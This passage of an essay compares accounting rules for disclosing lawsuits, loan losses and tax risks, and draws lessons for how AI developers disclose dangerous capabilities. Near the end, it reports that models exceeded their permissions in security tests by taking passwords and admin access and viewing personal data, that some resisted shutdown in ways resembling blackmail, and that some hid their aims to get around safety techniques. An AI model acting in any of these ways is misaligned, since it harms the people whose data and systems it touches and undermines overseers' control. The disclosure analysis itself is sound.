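| June 2016 | Mylan estimates damages of $114–260 million for 2015 alone, before a possible tripling by the court | Nothing |
| July 2016 | The department says it is ready to sue; Mylan offers $50 million | Nothing, and it records no loss in its August report |
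| October 2016 | Mylan agrees in principle to pay $465 million | The investigation and the loss, together |

In the SEC's view, a material loss was reasonably possible by the time Mylan filed its report for the third quarter of 2015, and probable by August 2016. The second date is hard to dispute, because Mylan had offered $50 million to settle eleven days before it filed its August report, and Deloitte presumes that a company offering to settle faces a probable loss.

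Mylan justified calling the EpiPen generic with a 1997 letter in which a Medicaid official had approved the classification. A company that sincerely relied on the letter might have considered a loss remote, but the Medicaid agency had told Mylan not to rely on it, and a Mylan employee had internally called the classification "a loose interpretation to begin with". Mylan had also disclosed similar investigations into its other drugs, so it can't have misunderstood the disclosure rule in general.

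Some of the Mylan finance staff who assessed the EpiPen case did not know about important developments in the investigation. The failure at General Motors was similar, but at Mylan other executives who helped prepare the accounts did know about them.

Mylan's annual reports also said that the government "may" disagree with the company, when it already had. The SEC alleged that this was misleading in itself, whether or not Mylan also had to disclose the investigation. An AI developer would be doing the same thing if it wrote that its models "may" someday help attackers when its own tests had already found that they could.

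Mylan agreed to pay $30 million without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's *Mylan to Pay $30 Million for Disclosure and Accounting Failure* (2019). That is about 6% of what it paid the Justice Department.

### How companies avoided the middle tier

In both cases, the company told investors nothing until it recorded a loss. Billings and colleagues quote a commentator who described General Motors as going "from remote to probable in the blink of an eye". According to Governance Intelligence's *New look costs*, critics of the rule complain that the first disclosure often comes only when a company records a material loss.

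A sudden jump to a higher likelihood tier isn't proof of dishonesty. A single document can turn a weak case into a strong one, and a company that rates a hundred suits at 5% should expect to lose about five of them. Late reclassification becomes suspicious when it happens repeatedly, or when internal estimates show that the company expected the loss. EisnerAmper's *Disclosure of Possible Losses* (2011) reports that SEC staff said in 2011 that they would review a company's earlier filings when it announced a material settlement. This works because the settlement identifies which earlier disclosures to check.

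A company can also disclose a case without publishing a figure or recording a loss, by writing that the loss "cannot be estimated". If Alder wrote this when it had an 80% chance of losing, it would avoid a $20 million reduction in profit and would not have to tell investors that it might pay $60 million.

Some companies said they couldn't estimate the loss with certainty, precision or confidence. The rule requires only a reasonable estimate, which can be a wide range, so these companies were applying a stricter test than the FASB had written. According to EisnerAmper, SEC staff accepted that a company might have no estimate early in a case, but thought it increasingly likely that the company could give at least a range as the case went on.

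Hennes found that companies more often said a loss "cannot be estimated" when they faced larger and likelier losses. This adds to the suspicion, though the reason may be innocent, since large cases may be harder to estimate. Either way, a reader who takes the phrase as neutral will underestimate the risk. In 2010, the FASB proposed a reform that would have made companies explain why they had no estimate, according to Mondaq's *FASB Proposes Changes to Loss Contingencies Disclosure Requirements*.

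Many companies described lawsuits in words, without numbers. A company that writes that it "intends to defend itself vigorously" and that an unfavorable outcome "could" be material has not committed itself to any particular outcome. Piercey's experiments suggest that vague words are also easier to justify to oneself. Investors objected most to the missing numbers. Speakers at a panel on the 2010 proposal traced this discontent mainly to settlements that came as a surprise because the company had given no earlier figures (Corporate Counsel Business Journal, *NYC Bar Program Litigation Contingency Reporting*).

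### The companies' defense

Companies argue that disclosing more about a lawsuit helps the other side. When the FASB proposed wider disclosure in 2008, 207 of the 231 letters it received by its deadline were critical, according to Treasury & Risk's *Protesters Pen Comments on Amending FAS 5* (2008). Critics feared that the proposal would leave companies vulnerable to greedy plaintiffs. According to Above the Law, they also objected that disclosing a company's view of a pending case would reveal confidential, legally privileged exchanges with its lawyers.

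Chen and colleagues found that chief executives who were lawyers withheld advance warnings mainly in the costliest cases. One would expect this if disclosure hurt companies in court, but also if executives simply wanted to postpone bad news.

There is some direct evidence that disclosure can attract lawsuits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Cost of Disclosure Regulation* (2018) summarizes research on insurance that covers companies' directors and officers against shareholder suits. The researchers concluded that the findings supported the companies' warnings, and that disclosure could lead lawyers to choose weak but profitable cases over stronger ones. However, evidence from shareholder suits is less informative about what happens when a company publishes its estimate for a case already in court.

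Companies also say they can't predict how lawsuits will end. David Greenwald, a lawyer quoted by Governance Intelligence, called litigation results "largely unpredictable". Companies' optimistic claims have a poor record, which is consistent with this but could equally reflect wishful thinking or spin. Unpredictability is a good reason to publish a wide range of possible losses, but it does little to justify calling a loss remote, since a company that can't predict the outcome can't be confident of winning.

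The courtroom argument applies much more to estimates and recorded losses than to the existence of a case, which the plaintiff already knows about. It also doesn't explain why companies with more debt would disclose less. And it fails for Mylan, which had given the Justice Department its own damages estimates. The department had them a year before the settlement, while Mylan's investors did not know there was an investigation.

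## What happened when accounting thresholds were changed

The likelihood tiers for lawsuits have stayed the same since 1975, so studies of lawsuit disclosures can't show what companies would have done under a different threshold. Rule changes are a better test because researchers can compare accounts from before and after them. The FASB tried to widen disclosure of lawsuits from 2008 to 2012 but failed. However, the FASB and the IASB removed the likelihood test for bank loans, and the FASB introduced a new likelihood test for taxes in 2006.

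### The 2008 proposal on lawsuits

Investors had told the FASB that the "reasonably possible" threshold left out many cases they wanted to know about. In June 2008 the board proposed requiring companies to disclose every contingency unless they had determined that a loss was remote.

FASB's 2008 proposal would have required disclosure of even a remote loss if the matter was likely to be resolved within a year and could have a "severe impact". It defined that as "a significant financially disruptive effect on the normal functioning of an entity" (quoted in Posner, *FASB proposes new Statement No. 5*, 2008), a higher bar than material but lower than catastrophic. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *FASB Proposes Significant Expansion of Disclosure Requirements for Loss Contingencies* (2008), the proposed rule covered even claims that nobody had made yet.

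Suppose Alder, the hypothetical heater manufacturer, has a 5% chance of losing a suit that would bankrupt it. Under the existing rule, it normally doesn't have to disclose the suit. Under the draft, it would have had to disclose the suit if the trial was six months away, but not if it was two years away. The time limit would have kept the list of remote disasters short, but it would also have left out slow-moving ones.

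The draft would also have removed a company's option to write that it could not estimate the loss. The company would have had to publish the amount claimed or, if the plaintiff had named none, its best estimate of the most it could lose. It would also have had to describe the most likely outcome. If these disclosures would hurt its position in court, the company could combine several cases into one figure and, in rare instances, leave out some information, but it could never omit the amount claimed or its estimate of the maximum loss.

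### Why "more than remote" looked like a lower threshold

Under the FASB's definitions, "more than remote" and "at least reasonably possible" cover the same losses. But lawyers, and researchers such as Fanning, treated the 2008 draft as lowering the threshold.

A 2004 auditing standard required auditors to report weaknesses in a company's financial controls if there was a "more than remote" chance of a material error. The audit regulator, the PCAOB, found that some auditors and companies took this to mean something much less likely than a reasonable possibility. It changed the wording to "reasonable possibility" in 2007, while maintaining that both phrases described the same threshold. *FASB Stakes A Claim On Disclosure Of Litigation Contingencies* (2009) reproduces the regulator's explanation. The misreading is consistent with experiments in which people left a gap between "remote" and "reasonably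 possible".

The draft also changed what a company should do when it did not know how likely it was to lose a lawsuit. Cleary Gottlieb explains that early in a case, a company may conclude that it has no basis for calling a loss reasonably possible, and so disclose nothing. Under the draft, a company with no basis for calling the loss remote would have had to disclose it, even though the probability separating "remote" from "reasonably possible" was the same.

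For AI, this default could matter more than the choice of words. A developer that has not finished testing a model for dangerous biological skills can't honestly call the danger either reasonably possible or remote. A law that requires disclosure unless the developer has shown the danger to be remote would cover that model and give the developer a reason to finish the tests.

In August 2009 the FASB decided to keep the old wording and to clarify that the two phrases mean the same thing.

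### The investors' case and the lawyers' objections

CFA Institute (2008), which represents investment professionals, supported most of the draft, including the rule on severe impacts. In its 2007 survey, members rated the importance of information about litigation at 4.0 out of 5 and its quality at 3.1. The ratings in 2003 were 4.1 and 2.8, so the gap between importance and quality had narrowed somewhat without any change in the threshold. The institute objected to letting companies choose whether to publish a likely range of losses, because in its experience they "will choose not to do so".

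Most of the other letters opposed the draft. Bill Ide, who led the American Bar Association's work on it, told CCBJ, a magazine for company lawyers, that a defendant would be "negotiating against itself" and that the plaintiff would treat the defendant's estimate as an admission. Cleary Gottlieb added that companies would respond by estimating low, and that investors could then sue them if the loss turned out larger. Disclosing a claim that nobody had made could also remind potential plaintiffs to sue before the legal deadline.

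The lawyers also wanted to protect their privileged exchanges with clients. Under an agreement between the bar and the accounting profession, lawyers tell auditors how they expect a case to end only in the relatively few cases where a loss is either probable or remote. Auditors therefore hear least from lawyers about cases in the middle tier, where most disclosure decisions fall. Requiring more detail about these cases would have meant drawing on advice that lawyers had so far kept confidential.

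The lawyers' argument about materiality was weaker. Ide said that many of them had long believed a remote event could not be material, even if its impact would be major, and cited *Basic v. Levinson*. But the Supreme Court's test in that case balances probability against magnitude, so a 5% chance of bankruptcy could well be material. Cleary Gottlieb was right that the FASB's severe-impact rule ignored probability, but the existing exemption for remote losses departs from the Court's test just as far because it mostly ignores magnitude.

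Few of these objections apply fully to AI. Test results are not legal advice, and a developer that finds a dangerous capability usually has no opponent in court. The fear of admissions does apply, because victims of a later disaster could cite a published estimate as proof that the developer knew of the danger.

### The retreat and the vote to stop

Representatives of the legal profession met FASB members and staff within weeks of the draft's publication. In March 2009 the board held public discussions with investors, companies, auditors and lawyers. Michael Young, a lawyer who took part, proposed that companies report what each side contends rather than predict who will win. *Litigation Contingency Reporting* (Young and Carnall 2011), a transcript of a public talk, includes his example of a manufacturer that fails to deliver $1 million of goods after lightning strikes its plant. The manufacturer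 would report that the customer is suing for breach of contract and that its own defense is an act of God. Investors would learn what was at stake and could judge the odds themselves.

The FASB adopted this principle, and its staff described it as a broad consensus, although *FASB Stakes A Claim On Disclosure Of Litigation Contingencies* notes that there was no vote. The principle works for lawsuits because the plaintiff has already published the opposing view. An AI developer's private test has no plaintiff, so readers would get only the developer's view unless outside evaluators could publish theirs.

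The board issued a second draft in July 2010. Gibson Dunn's *Financial Accounting Standards Board Issues Proposed Amendments to U.S. Accounting Standards* (2010) describes its terms, and the table compares them with the earlier ones.

| | Existing rule | 2008 draft | 2010 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold | At least reasonably possible | Anything the company has not found to be remote | At least reasonably possible |
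| Remote but severe losses | Normally no disclosure | Disclose if likely to be resolved within a year | Disclose some claims already made, at the company's judgment |
| Amount | An estimate, or a statement that none is possible | The amount claimed, or the maximum loss | As in the existing rule, plus public figures and the amount recorded |
| Most likely outcome | Not required | Required | Not required |
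| Exemption for information that could hurt in court | None | Limited | None |

Under the new draft, companies would no longer have had to make predictions in words, but they would have had to publish the amount they had recorded for their lawsuits. Young pointed out that this amount is itself a prediction, because a company records a loss only if it thinks the loss is probable. According to Cahill's *FASB Votes to Remove the Loss Contingencies Disclosure Project from its Agenda*, the FASB received more than 350 letters, and the vast majority opposed wider disclosure.

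Many opponents argued that the existing rule was good enough but companies weren't following it. In late 2010 the FASB postponed its decision and asked its staff to work with the SEC on enforcement. On July 9, 2012, it voted 5–2 to drop the project. Gibson Dunn's *FASB Votes Against Continuing Loss Contingency Disclosure Reform Project* (2012) reports that the majority considered the remaining problems a matter of compliance. The two dissenters wanted to continue with guidance on how companies describe their cases in words. According to Deloitte's *Disclosure of Certain Loss Contingencies* (2012), one reason for stopping was that disclosures had already improved because the SEC was paying more attention.

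The threshold never changed, so the episode is mainly evidence about enforcement. It suggests that regulators can increase disclosure under an existing rule by asking companies about it, though the gain may not last. Billings and colleagues found that the disclosure rate for lost cases fell over the following decade, as the SEC sent fewer letters.

While the FASB was deciding, companies that wanted to avoid a stricter rule had another reason to disclose more for a year or two. In January 2011, Young told practitioners that the board's next step would depend partly on what it saw in that season's annual reports, and urged companies to give investors some sense of the money at stake. AI developers' voluntary disclosures could likewise be fullest while lawmakers are still writing the rules.

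### Bank loans without the likelihood test

For many years, banks recorded a loss on loans only when there was evidence that the loss had already occurred. Under Statement No. 5, American banks also had to judge the loss probable. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, governments and regulators blamed this approach for reserves that were too small and came too late. The IASB's replacement, IFRS 9, took effect in 2018, and large American banks began applying the FASB's own replacement in 2020. Both standards require a bank to record the losses it expects, even if default is unlikely.

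The reserve for a loan is the amount outstanding, multiplied by the probability of default and by the share the bank would lose in a default. The two standards use different periods for the probability of default. Under IFRS 9, a new loan is in stage 1, and the bank uses the probability of default in the next 12 months. If the credit risk rises significantly, the loan moves to stage 2, and the bank uses the probability of default over the loan's remaining life. A loan that has gone bad is in stage 3. American banks use the lifetime probability for every loan from the start.

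Ormazabal, López-Espinosa and Sakasai (2020) use a ten-year loan of €450,000 as an example. The bank estimates a 0.035% chance of default in the next year and a 0.515% chance over the loan's life, and would lose 58.2% of the money in a default. The table shows the resulting reserves, rounded to the nearest €10.

| State of the loan | Old international rule | IFRS 9 | US expected-loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|
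| New, €450,000 outstanding | €0 | €90 | €1,350 |
| Payment 30 days late, €425,000 outstanding | €0 | €1,270 | €1,270 |
| Payment 90 days late, €407,000 outstanding | €216,770 | €236,870 | €236,870 |

The move to stage 2 multiplies the reserve by about 14, which gives a reader an early warning. But €1,270 is only about half a percent of the reserve the bank needs a year later. The example exaggerates the shortfall because it leaves the lifetime probability unchanged after the missed payment, and a real bank would probably raise it. Even so, the reserve for a single loan will be far too small if its default is a surprise. Expected-loss accounting helps most across thousands of loans, where the small reserves add up to a useful total.

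### Whether the new reserves were more informative

In *Switching from Incurred to Expected Loan Loss Provisioning*, López-Espinosa, Ormazabal and Sakasai (2021) studied large banks in 74 countries and found that the amounts banks set aside for loan losses predicted their later risk better under the new expected-loss rule than under the old incurred-loss rule. In the 2020 working paper, 189 of the 293 banks switched to IFRS 9 during the 2018 financial year, and the other 104 served as a comparison group.

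The improvement appeared only in countries where credit conditions had worsened most, as measured by the cost of insuring the government's debt. In those countries, provisions under the old rules were not significantly related to the volatility of a bank's share price over the following year. Under IFRS 9, extra provisions equal to 1% of a bank's assets were associated with daily volatility about one percentage point higher, a strong relationship given that the typical bank's daily volatility was about 1.8%. In the other countries, the change was small and not statistically significant.

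This pattern makes sense because a forward-looking estimate adds little when the outlook hasn't changed. The improvement was also greatest where bank supervisors had stronger powers, so enforcement was still needed under the better rule.

The one-off disclosures banks made when they switched rules provide cleaner evidence. Most banks published their reserves under both the old and new rules for the same loans on the same date, so only the accounting differed. Reserves were 24% larger on average under the new rules, and the median increase was 15%. At the Spanish bank CaixaBank they rose by 11%, from €6.8 billion to €7.6 billion. In the countries with worsening credit, larger increases were associated with lower share prices and a higher cost of insuring the banks' debt in the days around the announcement, so investors had evidently learned something that the old figures did not contain.

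López-Espinosa and colleagues traced the added information to loans that were not in default, for which banks had previously recorded nothing. These loans resemble lawsuits in which a loss is reasonably possible, which companies describe without giving numbers. Removing the likelihood test led banks to report figures for the risks on which their old accounts had been least informative.

Other things changed in the same period. IFRS 9 also reclassified some of the banks' other assets, though the researchers considered the amounts small. The study covers only the first year of the new rule. The American rule took effect just as the pandemic began, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison there very hard to interpret. In 2020, authorities softened the effects of the new standards, in some places by letting banks suspend them.

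### The new threshold and how banks avoided it

Ormazabal and colleagues found no sign that banks used the new rule to flatter their accounts where credit was worsening, even though estimating future losses requires more judgment than counting past ones. If anything, banks there smoothed their profits less than before, perhaps because the old rule had let them wait for proof of a loss while the new one required them to act on bad news. The researchers considered this evidence too weak to conclude that discretion had fallen.

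Bischof, Haselmann and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Implementing an Expected Credit Loss Model*, found clear signs of threshold gaming. IFRS 9 had removed one threshold but created another between stages 1 and 2. When a loan moves to stage 2, the bank's reserve for it rises about eightfold on average. In Germany, a loan stays in stage 1 as long as the bank's own rating of the borrower is investment grade. Some German banks had to adopt IFRS 9 and others did not, and many companies borrowed from both kinds, so the researchers could compare how two banks rated the same borrower.

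As the new rule came in, the banks subject to it became 7.3 percentage points less likely than the others to put a loan to the same borrower in stage 2. The researchers estimate that this cancelled about 24% of the intended increase in reserves. The ratings differed most at the investment-grade boundary and less for borrowers further from it. The banks mostly kept loans out of stage 2 by not downgrading borrowers, which is harder to detect than an unjustified upgrade. Banks with plenty of capital had less to gain and did this less.

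These results are close to what Dye's model of shadow standards predicts. They also fit the finding that the new reserves were more informative, since roughly three-quarters of the intended increase remained. An AI developer that must act when its own staff rate a model above a capability threshold is in the same position as these banks. Any bias in its ratings would be easiest to detect if a second organization with nothing to gain from the result rated the same model.

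The banks changed their lending as well as their ratings. German banks under IFRS 9 were 11 percentage points more likely than other German banks to end their relationship with a risky borrower that was still in stage 1. *Expected Losses, Unexpected Costs?* (Ertan, 2019) found that affected banks cut lending to small and medium-sized companies by a relative 23%. Some of these changes made the banks safer, but they also reduced borrowers' access to credit. These effects arise because recording a loss reduces a bank's profit and capital, so a rule that only required disclosure would probably have weaker effects.

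Banks could drop the likelihood test because they have long records of defaults on similar loans, while AI developers have no such record for catastrophes. The loan evidence supports reporting estimates for risks that are not yet probable, but it does not show that a developer could estimate a 0.5% risk nearly as accurately as a bank could.

### Taxes and the 50% test

Companies often claim tax savings that the authorities may later reject. Before 2007, American companies applied Statement No. 5 to these claims in different ways, and some kept no reserve unless they thought they would probably lose. In 2006, the FASB issued Interpretation No. 48 (FIN 48), which replaced these practices with a uniform test. A company may count a tax saving only if the law is more likely than not to support it. Otherwise, it must hold a reserve for the whole amount.

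A claim that passes may still need a reserve. Suppose a company claims $10 million and sees a 30% chance of keeping all of it in a settlement, a 30% chance of keeping $6 million and a 40% chance of keeping $2 million. The company counts the largest amount it has more than a 50% chance of keeping, which is $6 million, and reserves the other $4 million.

FIN 48 also requires a company to assume that the tax authority will examine every claim with full knowledge of the facts. Under the rule for unasserted claims, by contrast, a company can stay silent because nobody has noticed the problem. The FIN 48 assumption stops a company from counting on not being caught, but it also makes the reserves a poor forecast of payments, since the authorities do not examine everything.

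Leslie Robinson, Bridget Stomberg and Erin Towery found in *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2016) that only about a quarter of the reserved money went to tax authorities in settlements over the next few years. The precise, uniform threshold had made companies' accounts easier to compare, but reported tax expense did not become a better guide to later tax payments.

Tax enforcement also changed, which makes the test harder to interpret. From 2010 the US tax authority required large companies to list the uncertain claims for which they held reserves, which gave them a reason to hold fewer. Besides prediction, the reserves may be useful for showing how much a company would owe if the tax authority checked everything. A similar assumption would suit AI. A developer could report how dangerous a model would be if used by a skilled attacker who knew all its abilities, though readers would have to remember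 that this was not the developer's forecast of harm.

### The attempt to drop the test from IAS 37

In 2005 the IASB proposed removing the probability test from IAS 37. A company would have recorded every existing obligation and reflected the uncertainty in the amount recorded. With a 40% chance of having to pay $10 million, it would have recorded $4 million, whereas under the current rule it records nothing. This would have ended the sudden jump in the recorded amount at 50%, but a company with a single lawsuit would have recorded a sum it was certain never to pay. In 2010 the board was still considering changes to recording, measurement and disclosure, which Gibson Dunn noted would have moved the international rules further from the American ones. The IASB later set the project aside. Its current, narrower revision keeps the probability test, so nobody has yet seen how companies would report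 lawsuits without it.

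## Risk warnings without a likelihood threshold: securities filings and AI

Companies that sell shares to the American public must publish, along with their accounts, a list of risk factors, which are things that could harm an investment in them. The SEC sets no minimum likelihood for this list. A company can use the word "could" for both a lawsuit it expects to lose and an earthquake it doesn't expect to happen. In October 2026, Anthropic's list included a possible threat to humanity.

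### Why companies prefer to warn

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what filings must contain, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it "speculative or risky". Companies had long done this when offering shares, and in 2005 the SEC extended the requirement to annual reports. Likelihood still matters, because materiality under *Basic v. Levinson* depends on how probable and how large an event is. But the company weighs the two in private and usually publishes a paragraph without any probability.

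The law gives companies good reason to disclose a risk. Under a 1995 statute, investors generally can't sue over a forecast that turned out wrong if the company accompanied it with meaningful warnings. That protection does not cover an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. IPO buyers can sue over a material omission from the prospectus, the document describing the offering, without proving that anyone meant to mislead them. The directors and the banks selling the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care.

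Suppose that leaving out a risk has a 0.5% chance of causing a lawsuit that costs $20 million. The expected cost is $100,000, far more than a lawyer would charge for one paragraph. The same calculation applies to the next risk on the lawyer's list, so the company includes them all. While a company deciding whether to disclose a lawsuit under the likelihood tiers often gains by staying silent, it usually gains by writing more about risk factors, provided the extra text is vague enough not to help competitors or frighten buyers.

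Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu tested whether this strategy works in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2021). They found that judges and SEC staff were less likely to consider a company's risk factor section inadequate if it was longer or had more boilerplate. This is partly to be expected, because a longer list is more likely to mention whatever later goes wrong. But it means that judges and SEC staff have favored a style the SEC says it doesn't want.

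In 2020, the SEC tried to discourage long, generic lists of risks. It asked for "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones, and told companies to put generic risks at the end under a separate heading. A company whose risk section exceeds 15 pages must also add a summary of no more than two pages. However, these changes don't make a long list legally riskier than a short one.

### Whether readers learn anything

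John Campbell and colleagues studied the early years of the annual requirement in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014). They counted risk-related words and sorted them by type, such as financial, legal and tax risk. Companies that faced more risk wrote more, and those exposed mainly to one type gave that type more space. The disclosures were related to investors' assessment of the company's risk and to its market value, which suggests that investors learned something from them.

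A list of sixty risks may show by its length alone that a company is risky, without showing which of those risks matter.

The legal duty to disclose risk factors seems to have helped, mostly at companies that were less likely to be sued. Before 2005, companies could choose whether to include risk factors in their annual reports. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard found in *Carrot or Stick?* (2016) that during that period, companies with a higher risk of being sued disclosed more risks, updated their wording more and wrote more readably. Once the section became compulsory, the other companies improved and the gap narrowed. Fear of lawsuits can therefore lead companies to write better warnings, as well as to pad them.

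Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured the text more finely in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016). Their software counted names of people, places and organizations, along with dates, times, percentages and sums of money, and they divided the count by the number of words. "A fire at our Ohio plant in May 2024 cost us $12 million" has three such items in 13 words, while "A fire at one of our plants could be costly" has none. Investors reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk sections, and financial analysts could better assess the company's risk.

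Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence measured boilerplate in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (2017). They calculated what share of a report's words were in sentences containing a four-word phrase found in many companies' annual reports. They also tracked how much wording a company carried over from the year before, and how many sentences it repeated within the same report. All three measures rose between 1996 and 2013, while specificity fell. The median report roughly doubled in length, to nearly 50,000 words.

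To find out what had grown, they used an algorithm that groups words that tend to occur together, which gave them 150 topics. Three of these accounted for virtually all of the extra length, and risk factors were one. (The others were fair-value accounting and internal controls.)

These results are compatible with those of Campbell and Hope, who compared companies with one another. A specific warning can still be valuable when most of the text around it is getting worse, although it is harder to find.

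Readers may do better to look for changes. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, compared each company's reports with its earlier ones. Companies that had changed the text substantially went on to have much lower share returns than those that had changed little, but prices hardly moved when the reports came out. Investors had apparently missed bad news that they could have found by comparing two documents. Similarly, the most useful part of an AI developer's annual warning about dangerous capabilities may be what has changed since the previous year.

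### Warning about something that has already happened

In 2015, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed user data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that improper access to user data "could" harm its business, without mentioning that such access had already occurred. When the scale of the misuse became public in March 2018, the share price fell and shareholders sued. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle an SEC charge that it had presented the misuse as hypothetical.

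Facebook argued that a risk factor concerns the future and should not be read as a statement about the past. A federal appeals court had accepted a similar argument in 2015, in a suit by investors against Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC, over food-safety warnings. Facebook added that it had no reason in early 2017 to think the old incident would hurt its business. The defense also reflects a practical worry that companies might start listing every minor incident to be safe.

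The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the shareholders' claims over these warnings proceed in 2023. The U.S. Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but dismissed it about two weeks later without deciding the question. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore stands, and it binds the federal courts in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters.

The shareholders had the better argument, because most people who read that something "could" happen will assume that, as far as the writer knows, it hasn't. A New York judge made this point in 1996 using the example of a hiker who warns a companion about a possible ditch while knowing that the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

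But a company can easily comply with the ruling by writing that a problem "has occurred and may occur again". The phrase is true whether the problem has happened once or a thousand times. If every company adopts it, it will become boilerplate too.

### AI in companies' annual reports

The largest study of AI warnings in annual reports is *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* by Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025). They searched more than 30,000 reports by over 7,000 US-listed companies, covering 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". They checked 385 of the roughly 110,000 matches by hand and found that only two were unrelated to AI.

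The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, with most of the increase after 2022. By 2024, more companies warned about AI than described it as part of their business, and 26% of all companies mentioned it only as a risk. Companies probably copied some of these warnings defensively, but others may reflect real risks, since a bank that uses no AI can still lose money to criminals who do.

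Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues then classified 444 sentences from 50 companies: the ten largest technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business. Companies wrote most about legal risks, such as the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act, and about falling behind competitors. Harm to society came up less often and usually involved cyberattacks, fraud or privacy. The technology companies tended to attribute such harm to other people's misuse of AI and seldom to their own part in building it.

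Vague or standard wording was common in all three groups, but the researchers did not measure what share of the warnings were generic. Either of the measures above could supply that figure.

None of the 50 companies wrote about dangerous AI capabilities. One of them was Alphabet, whose Google DeepMind laboratory had published its first policy on such capabilities in 2024. A keyword search can miss relevant sentences, but the scope of the rule is a likelier explanation. Item 105 covers risks to an investment, and a company as large as Alphabet could reasonably conclude that advertising revenue and antitrust cases matter more to its shareholders than whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. A rule written for investors is therefore not a reliable way for the public to learn about these capabilities.

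### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's business depends almost entirely on frontier AI, so it had much less room to treat the subject as immaterial. It published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), on October 26. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk factors at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that they fill 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus.

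The dangers of AI explain only part of the length. The quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, though it has no comparable catastrophe to warn about. Much of Anthropic's list also covers ordinary business risks, such as losing key staff or committing to more computing power than its customers end up wanting.

Anthropic did distinguish between events that had happened and events that might happen. The table combines passages reported by Mills with others from *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) and *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

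| Subject | What Anthropic presents as fact | What it presents as possible or expected |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons | It expects future models to show them too |
| Safeguards | They are incomplete, and people have got around them | People may do so again |
| Hacking | Four models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests | AI systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention |
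| Resisting control | Models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist being shut down | AI could try to manipulate people |
| Oversight | Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims | Its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline |
| Catastrophe | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns | Advanced AI could threaten humanity |

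The left-hand column shows that Anthropic avoided Facebook's mistake. For example, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". That sentence doesn't indicate how often people had succeeded or what they did afterwards.

The account of the hacking incidents is more informative, because no other company could have copied it into its own filing. In one incident, according to Mills, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

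By contrast, the 61 words that ABC News quotes from the sentence on human extinction contain no name, place, date or number, so they would score zero on Hope's measure of specificity. The sentence would probably not count as boilerplate under Dyer's definition, because hardly any other company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", yet it gives a reader nothing to check. Hope's measure can also understate important information. The model's break-in would score low because the important facts are actions, while a company's street address would score high.

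The wording of the extinction sentence also creates some distance between Anthropic and the claim. It begins with "Concerns have been raised", and the concerns are about AI systems built and run without "appropriate safeguards". Readers might conclude that the danger comes from less careful companies, although Anthropic concedes elsewhere in the same section that its own safeguards are incomplete, so its systems may already partly fit that description. Readers have to connect the two passages themselves. In Fanning's experiment, minor lawsuits made a serious one look less threatening, which suggests that some readers will come away less worried than they should be.

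Anthropic also describes dangers mostly by their effect on the company, as the rule requires. It warns that if its models improve faster than its safety measures, the result could be "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". According to Nolan, it also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. This warning comes closest to stating how large the harm could be, but it gives no figure.

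In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about risks to people other than investors, and proposes a separate statement for the public. The objection is fair, but it applies more to the disclosure rule, Item 105, than to Anthropic. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against those of other people its conduct affects, but Item 105 does not require it to explain how.

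### The missing probability

Anthropic gives no probability in the passages on catastrophe that reporters quoted. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave one in a 2023 interview on the Logan Bartlett Show, where he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. Nolan describes this as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's estimate was broader. It covered models malfunctioning, people or countries misusing them, AI provoking conflict, and society failing to cope. Many of those outcomes would leave most people alive. The estimate also had no time limit and was not confined to Anthropic's models.

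Even with these qualifications, investors would have learned more from the number than from the word "could." If the danger were a lawsuit, Amodei's range would put it in the middle tier by Deloitte's percentages, and the company would have to disclose it. Anthropic did disclose the danger, but someone who read only the filing couldn't tell a 20% risk from a one-in-a-million risk that a cautious lawyer had added.

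Other employees have been blunter than the filing. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after a researcher quit and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. The State of AI identifies the colleague as Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Six weeks later, the prospectus described the same fear as "concerns" raised by unnamed people.

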